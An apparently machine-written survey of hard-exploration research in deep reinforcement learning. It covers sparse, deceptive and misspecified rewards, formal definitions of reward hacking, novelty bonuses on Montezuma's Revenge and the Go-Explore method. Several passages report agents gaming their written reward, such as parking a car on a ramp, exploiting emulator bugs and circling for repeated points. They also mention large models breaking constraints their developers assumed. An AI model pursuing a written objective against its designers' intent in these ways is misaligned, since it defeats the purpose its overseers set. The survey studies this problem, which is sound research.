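# Hard-exploration benchmarks in deep reinforcement learning and what solving them revealed

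## Sparse, deceptive and wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. This works well when rewards are frequent but badly on hard-exploration tasks, where rewards are so rare or so misleading that random trial and error almost never finds good behaviour. Two Atari 2600 games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, became the standard tests for such tasks. Go-Explore, a method that stores the states it has visited and returns to them, was the first to score far above human players on both.

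A reward can also be wrong. An agent maximises the reward as written, which may differ from what its designer intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, many of which involve this gap. Some agents scored well on their training signal without doing the task. Others broke a constraint that the developers believed the environment enforced. The collection includes recent large models as well as game-playing agents, so the problem persists in newer systems.

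Researchers working on hard exploration mostly took the reward as given and studied how an agent could find it. Whether that was safe depends on whether the reward was only hard to find or was one the agent should not have pursued.

### Terms and the Atari benchmark

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, for instance the current screen, and picks an action. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

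$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its average return, and training is a search for policies of high value. The search needs a source of new behaviour. The simplest is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, under which the agent does what has worked best so far but occasionally acts at random.

Most of the evidence on hard exploration comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, software built on an Atari 2600 emulator and described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). The agent sees a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward varies by game but is typically the change in score between one frame and the next. Bellemare and his co-authors wanted tasks made by an independent party, to avoid experimenter bias, so commercial games suited them. The researchers also didn't have to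 define good play, because the games' programmers had already provided a score, though they had meant it for human players who had their own reasons to play.

### Three faults and one corridor

Let $R$ be the reward as written and $R^*$ the reward that would capture the designers' intent. $R$ is sparse if the agent receives reward only after many correct actions. It is deceptive if the intended behaviour earns the highest total reward but early rewards lead the search away from that behaviour. It is misspecified if the behaviour that earns the highest total reward does poorly under $R^*$. Sparsity and deception make the optimum of $R$ hard to find, whereas misspecification makes the optimum itself undesirable.

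*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) shows how fixing one fault in a reward can introduce another. Suppose a household robot has to reach a coffee machine. A reward given only on arrival is sparse. A reward for closeness gives constant feedback, but it can draw the robot into a dead end near the machine. The robot may also knock over furniture or drive through a wall on the way.

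A numerical example in a toy corridor shows how the faults differ. The agent starts five steps to the left of a door, and at each step it can move left, move right or stand still. The designer wants the agent to open the door, so $R^*$ is 100 for opening it and 0 for anything else.

In version A, $R$ is also 100 at the door and zero elsewhere, and an episode lasts five steps. The agent gets the reward only if it moves right all five times. An agent that acts at random does this on average once in $3^5 = 243$ episodes, and the other 242 give it no information about which moves were good.

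Version B subtracts 1 from the reward for each step to the right. Reaching the door still gives the best total, which is now 95. But an agent that takes three steps right and stops gets −3, and random play averages $100/243 - 5/3$, or about −1.3. Standing still gets 0. Until the agent first opens the door, all its experience favours standing still, so the more it learns from that experience, the less likely it is to reach the door.

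Version C removes the step cost and the five-step limit and puts a coin at the left end of the corridor, ten steps from the start. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it stands on the coin, for up to 1,000 steps. The first of these rewards locks the door, so the agent can't collect them and then go through the door. The best policy under $R$ stays on the coin until the episode ends, for a total reward of 1,000 under $R$ and 0 under $R^*$.

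| Version | Best behaviour under $R$ | Total under $R$ | Total under $R^*$ | Effect of a better explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sparse | open the door | 100 | 100 | finds the door |
| B, deceptive | open the door | 95 | 100 | finds the door despite the losses |
| C, misspecified | collect coins | 1,000 | 0 | finds the coin sooner |

In version C, an agent that moves left and right at random reaches the door before the coin two times in three, because the door is half as far away. If it settles for the first reward it finds, it will usually do what the designer wanted, but only because it hasn't found the coin. An agent that explores the whole corridor before settling solves versions A and B, but in C it finds both rewards and picks the coin, worth 1,000, over the door, worth 100. Its training record would look like a success because the return would rise tenfold.

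Version B has a published counterpart in "deep sea", one of the tests in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), each designed to isolate a single ability. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns and drops one row per step, moving left with no penalty or right with a penalty of 0.01/N. If it moves right every time, it receives an extra 1. The best return is therefore 0.99, and every other sequence returns zero or less (*Space-sampled Value Decay*, 2026). Random play succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$, which is one episode in 1,024 for ten rows and about one in $10^{15}$ for fifty. Of the three standard agents that Osband and his co-authors ran on grids of up to fifty rows, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was built for efficient exploration, performed well on the larger ones.

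Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provide the evidence for version C in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated settings, trained agents on them, and measured the intended reward separately. In one setting, the agent controls a car merging onto a motorway. The intended reward was a short average commute, but the agent was trained on a reward for high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks parked the car on the ramp, which kept the other traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. The faulty reward did no such harm in the other four cases, so a stronger agent does not always turn a flaw in the reward into a failure. Pan and his co-authors varied the agent's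 network size, training length, and precision of actions and observations, but not its method of exploration, so the result supports the corridor by analogy.

Ecoffet and his co-authors argue that better exploration can also help prevent unintended behaviour. Attempts to write dense, helpful rewards often cause such behaviour, they say, and designers would not need to make them if agents could cope with sparse rewards. A reward for putting a cup in a cupboard leaves less room for error than one that scores every movement of a robot's arm. The argument holds as long as the sparse reward is right. If it is wrong, a good explorer is more likely to find and exploit a flaw that a poor one might have missed.

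### Where "deceptive" comes from

The word "deceptive" came from evolutionary computation, which breeds programs by selection over many generations. Goldberg used it in 1987 for problems in which good small pieces of a solution do not combine into the best whole. Lehman and Stanley, who both later worked on Go-Explore, broadened the meaning in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) to include any problem whose objective a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach in a reasonable time. They illustrate deception with the woven finger trap, which tightens when the victim pulls and loosens when the victim pushes the fingers together, a move that seems to make matters worse. Their definition would cover sparse rewards too, but their main experiment is a clear case of deception in the narrow sense.

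A simulated robot has a fixed time to cross a two-dimensional maze. It has six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal, and an algorithm called NEAT evolves the small neural network that steers it. In one condition, NEAT selects robots by fitness, $f = b - d$, where $d$ is the robot's distance from the goal at the end of its run and $b$ is a constant. The maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, so a robot that drives into one scores better than a robot that has started along the real route. Fitness is still highest at the goal, so in the terms used above, $R$ has the right optimum and a misleading slope, as in version B.

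The second condition was novelty search, which takes no account of the goal. It scores a robot by how far its final position $x$ lies from the $k$ nearest final positions $\mu_i$ among the current population and a stored list of earlier discoveries:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

A robot scores low if it gets stuck in a familiar corner and high if it stops somewhere new. A third condition assigned fitness at random, as a control.

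Fitness search was guided by closeness to the goal, an obvious measure of progress. On the easier of two mazes, fitness search and novelty search both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for fitness search. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while fitness search did no better than random selection, succeeding in 3 runs compared with 4.

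Lehman and Stanley also found a case where novelty search performs poorly. When they removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that a robot could drive off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for fitness search. Robots could keep reaching new places outside without learning to navigate the inside. Seeking novelty works when the environment limits how many different things an agent can do, as an adventure game with a fixed set of rooms does.

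They concluded that the problem may be the pursuit of objectives itself, not the search algorithm. The maze experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Novelty search stopped using the objective to guide the search, but still used it to test whether each robot had reached the goal. Without that test, the search would never have stopped. If the test had been wrong, novelty search would still have passed it.

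### When a reward is hackable

The definition of misspecification above looks only at the best policy under $R$, and real training often stops well short of that. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a definition that compares any two policies. Take an environment and a set of policies. Two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

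$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If $J_1$ is the return under the intended reward and $J_2$ is the return under the written one, moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises $J_2$ and lowers $J_1$.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the written reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, the robot can never get a higher reward for a result the owner values less. If the written reward covers only the attic, the robot gets more for cleaning the attic (1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (0), although the owner values the first result at 1 and the second at 2. Whether an omission is harmless depends on how much the omitted parts are worth together.

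Their main theorem says that harmless simplifications of this kind do not exist once the robot may choose among all policies, including random ones. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state times the reward for doing so. Changing the reward function changes only the weights in this sum. Unless two reward functions rank all policies identically, or one of them is indifferent between all policies, some small shift in behaviour raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. This remains true if only nearly optimal policies are considered. Harmless simplifications can exist when the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, as the cleaning robot does. It has only eight, because it either cleans each room or does not.

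Version B of the corridor shows how strict the definition is. Random play averages −1.3 under $R$ but about +0.4 under $R^*$, because it opens the door once in 243 episodes, while standing still gets 0 under both. Standing still is therefore better under $R$ and worse under $R^*$, which makes the pair hackable even though the best policy under $R$ is the one the designer wants. There is no such conflict among deterministic policies, because each of them either opens the door or earns at most 0.

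Skalse and his co-authors concede that their definition may be too strict and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) instead proposed a threshold under which hacking occurs when a policy trained on the written reward does worse on the intended one than some ordinary base policy. If the base policy is an agent that wanders at random, Version B doesn't count as hacking but Version C does, because the wanderer opens the door in two episodes out of three and the coin collector never does.

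Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking depends on the set of available policies, and this is the part that is useful for hard exploration. They make no assumption about how training proceeds, and conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the available policies or the optimisation. A hard-exploration task imposes such a limit by accident, because a policy that the agent cannot find does no damage. Better exploration removes the limit, so the written reward must then also work for policies that nobody has seen before.

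### The score as the goal

Odd behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether a game's reward is deceptive or wrong. In the Arcade Learning Environment's first benchmarks, an agent that did nothing beat every learning agent at Tennis, because a player who refuses to serve loses no points. Seven years later, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, still saw agents learn to do nothing in Tennis and in Pitfall. The fault in Tennis is deception, because winning scores more than refusing to play and a better explorer would get past it. But it resembles an exploit, meaning behaviour that earns a high written score in a way the designers did not intend. Pan and colleagues list as reward hacking some agents that circle for small repeated rewards in Bank Heist and Kangaroo, but they call the loops sub-optimal, which makes these cases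 deception too by the definitions used here. Telling deception from an exploit requires knowing the highest total that $R$ allows, and in a hard-exploration game nobody knows that total until some agent reaches it.

Bugs in the game or emulator raise the same difficulty. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the usual time limit and found by chance that BattleZone could freeze, so that 20 hours of random actions neither scored points nor ended the game. The freeze did not help any agent. Pan and colleagues found a bug in River Raid that keeps the player's plane stationary at the start of the level. Some of their agents exploited it because the specified reward in that experiment favored staying alive without shooting. The intended reward was the ordinary game score, so even this study of wrong rewards used the Atari score to represent what people want.

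*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) includes a table that sorts the Atari games by difficulty of exploration. In the easy games, the $\epsilon$-greedy rule is enough for a high score. The table divides these games by whether the rule finds a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. Eight games have one, including Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest and Road Runner. The paper calls this behaviour "optimal from an ALE perspective but uninteresting to humans". The table divides the hard games only into those with dense rewards and those with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. It has no category for hard games with an exploit. Such a category would have been hard to fill, because exploits were identified from what a simple explorer ended up doing, and a simple explorer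 makes almost no progress on the hard games.

The hard games thus became benchmarks before anyone could know what a capable agent would do to maximize their scores. When agents did solve them, they could reach the highest scores for the first time, and could also exploit whatever the scores had left out. But the score was also the measure of success. A benchmark that reports only $R$ treats it as equal to $R^*$, so an agent that had found the equivalent of the coin would have set a record. Did solving these tasks expose wrong objectives, or did using the score as the goal hide them?

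## Montezuma's Revenge and agents rewarded for novelty

Montezuma's Revenge, which Parker Brothers published in 1984, is a platform game about an explorer called Panama Joe in an underground Aztec pyramid. Joe runs, jumps and climbs ladders and ropes. Skulls, snakes, spiders and laser gates kill him, and some floors vanish and reappear on a timer. He scores points by collecting jewels, keys and tools and by opening doors, each of which uses up a key.

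Each level of Montezuma's Revenge on the Atari 2600 has 24 rooms, arranged on four floors of three, five, seven and nine. The player starts in the middle of the top floor and has to reach a treasure room at the left end of the bottom floor. The game has three distinct levels, and *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) notes that every level after the third is nearly identical to it.

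Even the first points are hard to get. Joe has to go down a ladder, cross on a hanging rope, go down another ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key. He then has to retrace his route to one of two locked doors. A mistake usually kills him, and the score stays at zero until he touches the key.

The first level is also deceptive. It has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any one of the doors. Two of the doors block the way to the treasure room, so a player who wants to finish the level can open only two of the other four, even though opening any of them earns points immediately.

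### Why DQN scored zero

DQN, or deep Q-network, was the first deep learning agent to play many Atari games well. Its neural network takes in the screen and estimates the return that would follow each joystick action. The agent chooses actions by applying the $\epsilon$-greedy rule to these estimates. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next screen. If every reward is zero, the estimates give the agent no basis for choosing one action over another.

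Random play finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million, according to Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They therefore doubt that poor exploration alone explains DQN's failure. An agent also has to learn from a rare success, and DQN learns slowly because each update carries information about a reward back by only one step. Discounting makes this worse, since a reward 300 steps away keeps only 5% of its value with $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 74% with $\gamma = 0.999$. Later agents with better learning rules but no special exploration method reliably reached about 2,500 points.

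### Paying for rare visits

The main remedy before Go-Explore was intrinsic reward, which the algorithm pays itself for reaching new or surprising states. The agent trains on the sum

$$r = e + \beta i,$$

where $e$ is the reward from the game, $i$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ sets its weight.

The simplest version counts visits. If the agent has been in a state $n$ times, it receives a bonus of $i = 1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bonus is half as large on the fourth visit as on the first, and a tenth as large on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average over $n$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bonus is largest in the states the agent knows least about.

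Counting fails on images, because an exact screen rarely occurs twice and nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues solved this in their 2016 paper with pseudo-counts, which let similar screens share their visits. A density model estimates how probable a screen $x$ is, given all the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be that probability before the model trains on $x$ and $\rho'$ the probability after it has trained on $x$ once more. A familiar screen barely changes the model, while a new one changes it a lot. The pseudo-count is

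$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

If the model only records frequencies and $x$ has appeared in 4 of 100 frames, then $\rho = 4/100$ and $\rho' = 5/101$, and the formula returns exactly 4. If a screen is new to the agent but resembles earlier ones, and its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, its pseudo-count is about 0.5. If another screen's probability rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0101, its pseudo-count is about 99.

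The bonus in their main experiment was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N} + 0.01}$, which gives 0.5 for a new screen, 0.07 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 0.5, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 99. Their density model shrank each screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels and predicted each pixel from its neighbours. They tested the pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for a completed crossing started near zero and grew in step with the real number of crossings, but stayed well below it.

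After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms and the agent without it had seen two. The average score with the bonus was 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

But the bonus's success also depended on the learning rule. Bellemare and his co-authors trained their agent partly on the full return of each episode, which passes information about a reward back many steps at once. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) tested the bonus and the full returns separately, using a more accurate density model called PixelCNN. On the hardest sparse-reward games, neither gave a significant benefit alone, but together they produced rapid progress. The bonus fades as the agent collects it, so an agent that learns slowly can fail to benefit from it.

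### Paying for prediction errors

Random network distillation, or RND, measures novelty without counting. It uses two neural networks that each turn a screen into a list of numbers. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. The predictor $\hat{f}$ trains on the screens that the agent visits and learns to produce the same numbers as the target. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between their outputs:

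$$i(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the target's output for a screen is (0.8, −0.3). On the agent's first visit the predictor outputs (0.1, 0.2), so the bonus is $0.7^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.74$. After many visits to similar screens it outputs (0.75, −0.28), and the bonus falls to about 0.003. The target's numbers only give the predictor something to learn and have no meaning in the game. The predictor matches them best on screens it has seen often.

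A predictor that copied the target perfectly on every screen would end all bonuses, including those for places the agent had never been. Burda and his colleagues tested whether this happens using images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on that digit fell as the number of examples grew, so in practice the predictor did not learn to copy the target everywhere.

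The researchers also let the intrinsic return continue across games, because an agent might avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room if losing the game cut off all future bonuses. They ended the return from the game's own rewards at "game over". Otherwise, they reasoned, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

They also clipped every game reward to between −1 and 1 during training, a common practice that makes a key count as much as a valuable jewel. So even apart from the bonus, their agents were not maximising the game score. Most experiments ran 128 copies of the game at once for a total of 1.97 billion frames, just over a year of play at normal speed. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run finished the level once, with a score of 17,500.

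### The scores before Go-Explore

The figures below are published results that Ecoffet and his co-authors collected in 2019. Go-Explore exceeded all of them that year.

| Player | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0 |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,705 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation | 11,347 |
| Expert human | 34,900 |

The agents' figures are not strictly comparable. The 3,705 comes from *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, which took the highest score reached during 150 million frames and averaged it over three runs. For RND, Burda and colleagues list a final average of 8,152, and 10,070 for a larger experiment with 1,024 copies of the game. They also report that scores varied greatly between runs, probably because they depended heavily on discrete choices such as leaving the first room by the left or the right door. RND beat the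 average human by any of these figures, but a gap of a thousand points between two methods could be due to chance.

RND rarely finished the first level because its bonus could get the agent to try or avoid an object, but not to save keys for doors it would reach much later. Ecoffet and his co-authors proposed a more general explanation for the plateau, which is that agents rewarded for novelty lose track of promising places and fail to return to them.

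### A second objective

With a novelty bonus $i$ added, the agent maximises $e + \beta i$, while the designers want a high game reward $e$. The behaviour with the highest sum may have a low $e$, so the bonus can be misspecified like any other hand-written reward.

In many games, seeking novelty also raises the score. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward and no signal that a game had ended. In about three quarters of the Atari games, the better of the two main versions still scored more than random play. In Breakout, hitting bricks creates new patterns, while losing sends the agent back to a wall it has seen many times. The paper suggests that game designers lay out rewards to lead players through new material. But in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious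 agent could do worse than a random one.

The study also revealed a bug in the environment. Two curiosity-driven agents playing Pong learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator began to cycle through background colours and stopped responding to the controls. This disrupted the agents' play and gave them no lasting benefit.

Prediction error fails as an exploration bonus when part of the environment stays unpredictable. Suppose an agent's bonus is the squared error of its prediction of what happens next, and it can toss a coin that comes up 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so each toss earns a bonus of 0.25 forever. A new room may give a larger bonus at first, but that bonus falls to zero as the agent learns what is there, so the coin eventually becomes the best source of reward. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a television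 showing static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curiosity.

The curiosity study tested this thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, which the agent had to cross to reach a goal worth 1 point. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with one. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. One of the tested bonuses was designed to exclude whatever the agent could not influence, which should have filtered out ordinary static, but it failed here because the agent's own action changed the channel.

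Montezuma's Revenge turned out to have a version of the noisy-TV problem. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues compared RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, keeping the rest of the method the same. The agent with the next-screen bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored 400, against 8,152 for RND. The cause was sticky actions, a test rule under which the emulator repeats the previous action with 25% probability so that memorised sequences fail. Near the edge of a room, the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across, and the two possible screens looked very different, so its prediction errors stayed high and it kept earning the bonus.

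RND only partly avoids this trap. It predicts the target's fixed output for the current screen instead of the next event, so uncertainty about the next event doesn't increase the bonus. But a television that shows a new pattern of static each time keeps producing new screens. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) built a maze with such a television and found that RND agents kept watching it. Adding a memory of past surprises, which lowered the bonus for familiar kinds of surprise, made them watch less. The agent with this memory was the only one with a bonus to outscore an agent without one, by 0.90 to 0.85.

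RND agents had another odd habit, which Burda and his co-authors called "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to bring about and therefore rare in the agent's experience. In one recorded episode, many peaks in the bonus came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and some came when it lost a life, which fits this explanation. The researchers observed the habit by watching agents play and report no count of how often it happened.

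The game score reveals these two faults to different degrees. An agent stuck between two rooms scores 400, so the failure shows in the results. An agent that dances with skulls after collecting its usual points may lose no points, so two agents with the same score can differ in how much needless danger they seek. Researchers could use the score to check the bonus because they measured it separately, but the score could not reveal its own flaws.

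One remedy for the noisy TV is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. If the error on some event is $e_n$ before a new observation and $e_{n+1}$ after it, the bonus is $e_n - e_{n+1}$. For the coin this is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$, so tossing it soon earns no bonus. Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 1991, but Burda and his co-authors thought such methods required too much computation to use at scale. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes a version meant to reduce the computation enough, based on the cumulative improvement of the agent's model of its world. It tests this version on a 30-by-30 grid where half the cells show random images and the agent starts on the edge of the noisy half. The comparison includes one RND agent that receives its position and another that receives the noisy images, which separates the novelty of a place from the novelty of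 an image. Because the grid is much simpler than Montezuma's Revenge, this work is more informative about what a bonus should reward than about how to finish a hard game.

### Did the gains carry over?

Each new bonus came with other changes, such as a different learning algorithm or far more training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) held these constant to find out what the bonuses contributed. They separately added four bonuses to Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. The bonuses were two forms of pseudo-counts, RND, and a prediction-error bonus called ICM. They trained each version for 200 million frames with sticky actions and averaged the results over five runs. They compared these versions with the $\epsilon$-greedy rule and with NoisyNets, which explores by adding random noise to the network's weights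 and uses no bonus.

On Montezuma's Revenge the bonuses clearly helped. RND and both forms of pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, while the $\epsilon$-greedy agent did poorly and ICM did only a little better. But RND was no better than the pseudo-counts of 2016, so its higher published scores must have depended heavily on other parts of the method or on longer training.

The advantage largely disappeared on the six other games that Bellemare and his co-authors had classed as hard with sparse rewards. There was no visible difference between the bonuses and the $\epsilon$-greedy rule on these games, except on Gravitar, where $\epsilon$-greedy won by a significant margin. The games had been classed as hard because DQN failed on them, and a better learner could match the bonus methods without special exploration. Matching them still left most of the games unsolved. An earlier version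 of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), reported that on five of the six games the bonus methods did no better than $\epsilon$-greedy and stayed well below human level.

The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse overall across all 60 Atari games. The bonuses improved performance on a few games and reduced it on others by about as much. Only NoisyNets gave a consistent gain, though it did badly on Montezuma's Revenge.

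The researchers tested whether tuning or training length could explain the result. Standard practice was to tune a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then apply the same settings to other games, which might have made the agents explore too much. Tuning on five easier games instead did not change the overall result, and neither did extending training on the hard games to a billion frames.

The study's results for RND are limited because it tested the bonus without the separate treatment of intrinsic and game returns that Burda and his co-authors had combined with it. They had also used a different learning algorithm, PPO, and with it RND raised the average score on Venture from 0 to 1,859. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained an agent to learn which part of the screen it controls and rewarded it for reaching new situations. This bonus raised PPO's score from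 942 to 11,000 on Private Eye and from 29 to 11,618 on Montezuma's Revenge, but barely changed Venture, where PPO already scored 1,875 without it. PPO without a bonus thus scored 0 on Venture in one paper and 1,875 in the other. A bonus can therefore look essential or useless depending on the agent it is added to, which supports the case for testing all bonuses on the same agent.

No later bonus method has clearly replaced RND on this game. *RLeXplore* (2024), a software library for comparing intrinsic rewards, combined eight of them with PPO on Montezuma's Revenge, and only RND achieved significant results. Ali Taïga and his co-authors thought the field was wrong to rely on a single game. Researchers had used the score on Montezuma's Revenge to measure exploration in general and tuned their methods to raise it. The score rose from 0 to above 11,000, while exploration on most other Atari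 games hardly improved.

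## How Go-Explore solved Montezuma's Revenge

Ecoffet and colleagues thought that agents rewarded for novelty got stuck in Montezuma's Revenge for two reasons, which they called detachment and derailment. Detachment means losing track of a promising place to explore from. Derailment means failing to get back to such a place because the agent's exploratory random actions throw it off course on the way. Go-Explore counters detachment by keeping an archive of the places it has visited, and derailment by returning to one of them before taking any random actions.

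### Losing a frontier

The standard example of detachment is an agent that starts each episode between the entrances to two mazes. By chance it goes west first, and the novelty bonus draws it halfway through the west maze. Some random actions then take it into the east maze, which is also full of uncollected bonuses, and it explores there until none are left. The best place to explore is now the middle of the west maze, but the agent has already collected the bonuses on the way there, so it has no incentive to go back. Its neural network has probably also lost the route, because training on new situations tends to overwrite what a network learned earlier. If the bonuses were restored over time, the agent could repeat the same cycle.

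Even occasional random actions can cause derailment. Suppose a place lies 500 exact actions from the start and any random action ruins the attempt. An agent that acts at random 1% of the time gets back with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about once in 150 attempts. Cutting random actions to 0.1% raises the success rate to 61%, but then fewer than one in ten visits would include a random action in the next 100 steps, so the agent hardly explores when it arrives. Many algorithms start with a high rate of random actions and lower it during training, so the agent first reaches distant places when it has almost stopped exploring.

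Both explanations were hypotheses. Go-Explore's success fits them, but Go-Explore differs from earlier agents in several ways, so its scores do not show how much each problem held those agents back.

### The exploration phase

The archive begins with a single entry, the opening state of the game. Each entry holds a saved copy of the emulator's state, the sequence of actions that led there from the start, the score along the way and the length of the sequence. Go-Explore then repeats five steps:

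1. Select a cell from the archive at random, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Restore the emulator to the state saved for that cell.
3. Take 100 random actions, each of which repeats the previous action with 95% probability.
4. Map every screen along the way to a cell.
5. Add any new cells to the archive, and update old ones if the new route is better.

No neural network takes part in this phase.

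For the first step, the 2021 version by Ecoffet and colleagues generally selects each cell with a probability proportional to

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C_{\text{seen}} + 1}},$$

where $C_{\text{seen}}$ is the number of rounds of exploration that passed through the cell. Suppose the archive holds 99 old cells with a count of 9,999 each and one new cell with a count of 1. The old cells have a weight of 0.01 each, or 0.99 together, and the new cell has a weight of 0.71. Go-Explore selects the new cell 42% of the time, compared with 1% if it chose uniformly.

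Go-Explore decides where the next round starts using almost the same formula as the count-based bonus $1/\sqrt{n}$. A bonus works only if the network learns from it how to reach rare states again, but Go-Explore doesn't need this learning because it uses the count directly to pick the starting point.

The 2019 version without domain knowledge favored new cells less than the 2021 formula did. It gave each cell a weight of $1 + 0.1/\sqrt{n} + 0.3/\sqrt{m}$, where $n$ is the number of times Go-Explore had selected the cell and $m$ is the number of times it had seen the cell, with small constants to avoid division by zero. A cell seen once and never selected had a weight of about 4.5, and a cell seen 10,000 times and selected 100 times had a weight of about 1.01. The new cell was therefore about four times as likely to be selected, compared with about 70 times under the 2021 formula.

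Restoring a saved state takes no playing time. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes two slower ways to return to a cell. If the same actions always have the same result, the agent can replay the stored actions. Otherwise, it can train a policy to travel to the cell. By restoring states, Go-Explore solved the first level 45 times faster than it would have by replaying actions.

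The shortcut caused a dispute about what counts as solving the game, but emulator access alone does not explain the result. UCT, a standard planning algorithm that tries out moves in the emulator before each real one, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. Fractal Monte Carlo, a planner that also favours unfamiliar states, reached 5,600. Both planners start over after every move and keep no lasting record of the states they have visited.

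In the third step, the agent takes 100 random actions, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action each time. It acts once every four frames, so the 100 actions last just under seven seconds. Because the agent makes a fresh choice only about once in 20 actions, Joe keeps running or climbing for more than a second at a time. If it picked each action independently, he would mostly jitter on the spot. The repetition is part of the search and is separate from the sticky actions in the final test.

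### What counts as the same place

In the fourth step, Go-Explore groups similar states into a single archive entry, called a cell. The 2019 version without domain knowledge shrank each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight grey levels, and put screens that then looked identical in the same cell. Each pixel in the small image averages a block of the original screen about 15 pixels wide and 26 high, so moving Joe by a pixel or two often leaves the cell unchanged.

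If cells are too fine, the archive fills up with near-copies of the same state. If they are too coarse, an important new state can look like an old one, and the search stops. The 2019 cells contained no facts about the game, but Ecoffet and colleagues found the settings for them by trying many combinations.

The 2021 version adjusts the settings automatically as the search proceeds. It takes a sample of recent frames, tries different image sizes and numbers of grey levels, and keeps the settings with the highest value of

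$$O = \frac{H}{\sqrt{\,|n/T - 1| + 1\,}}.$$

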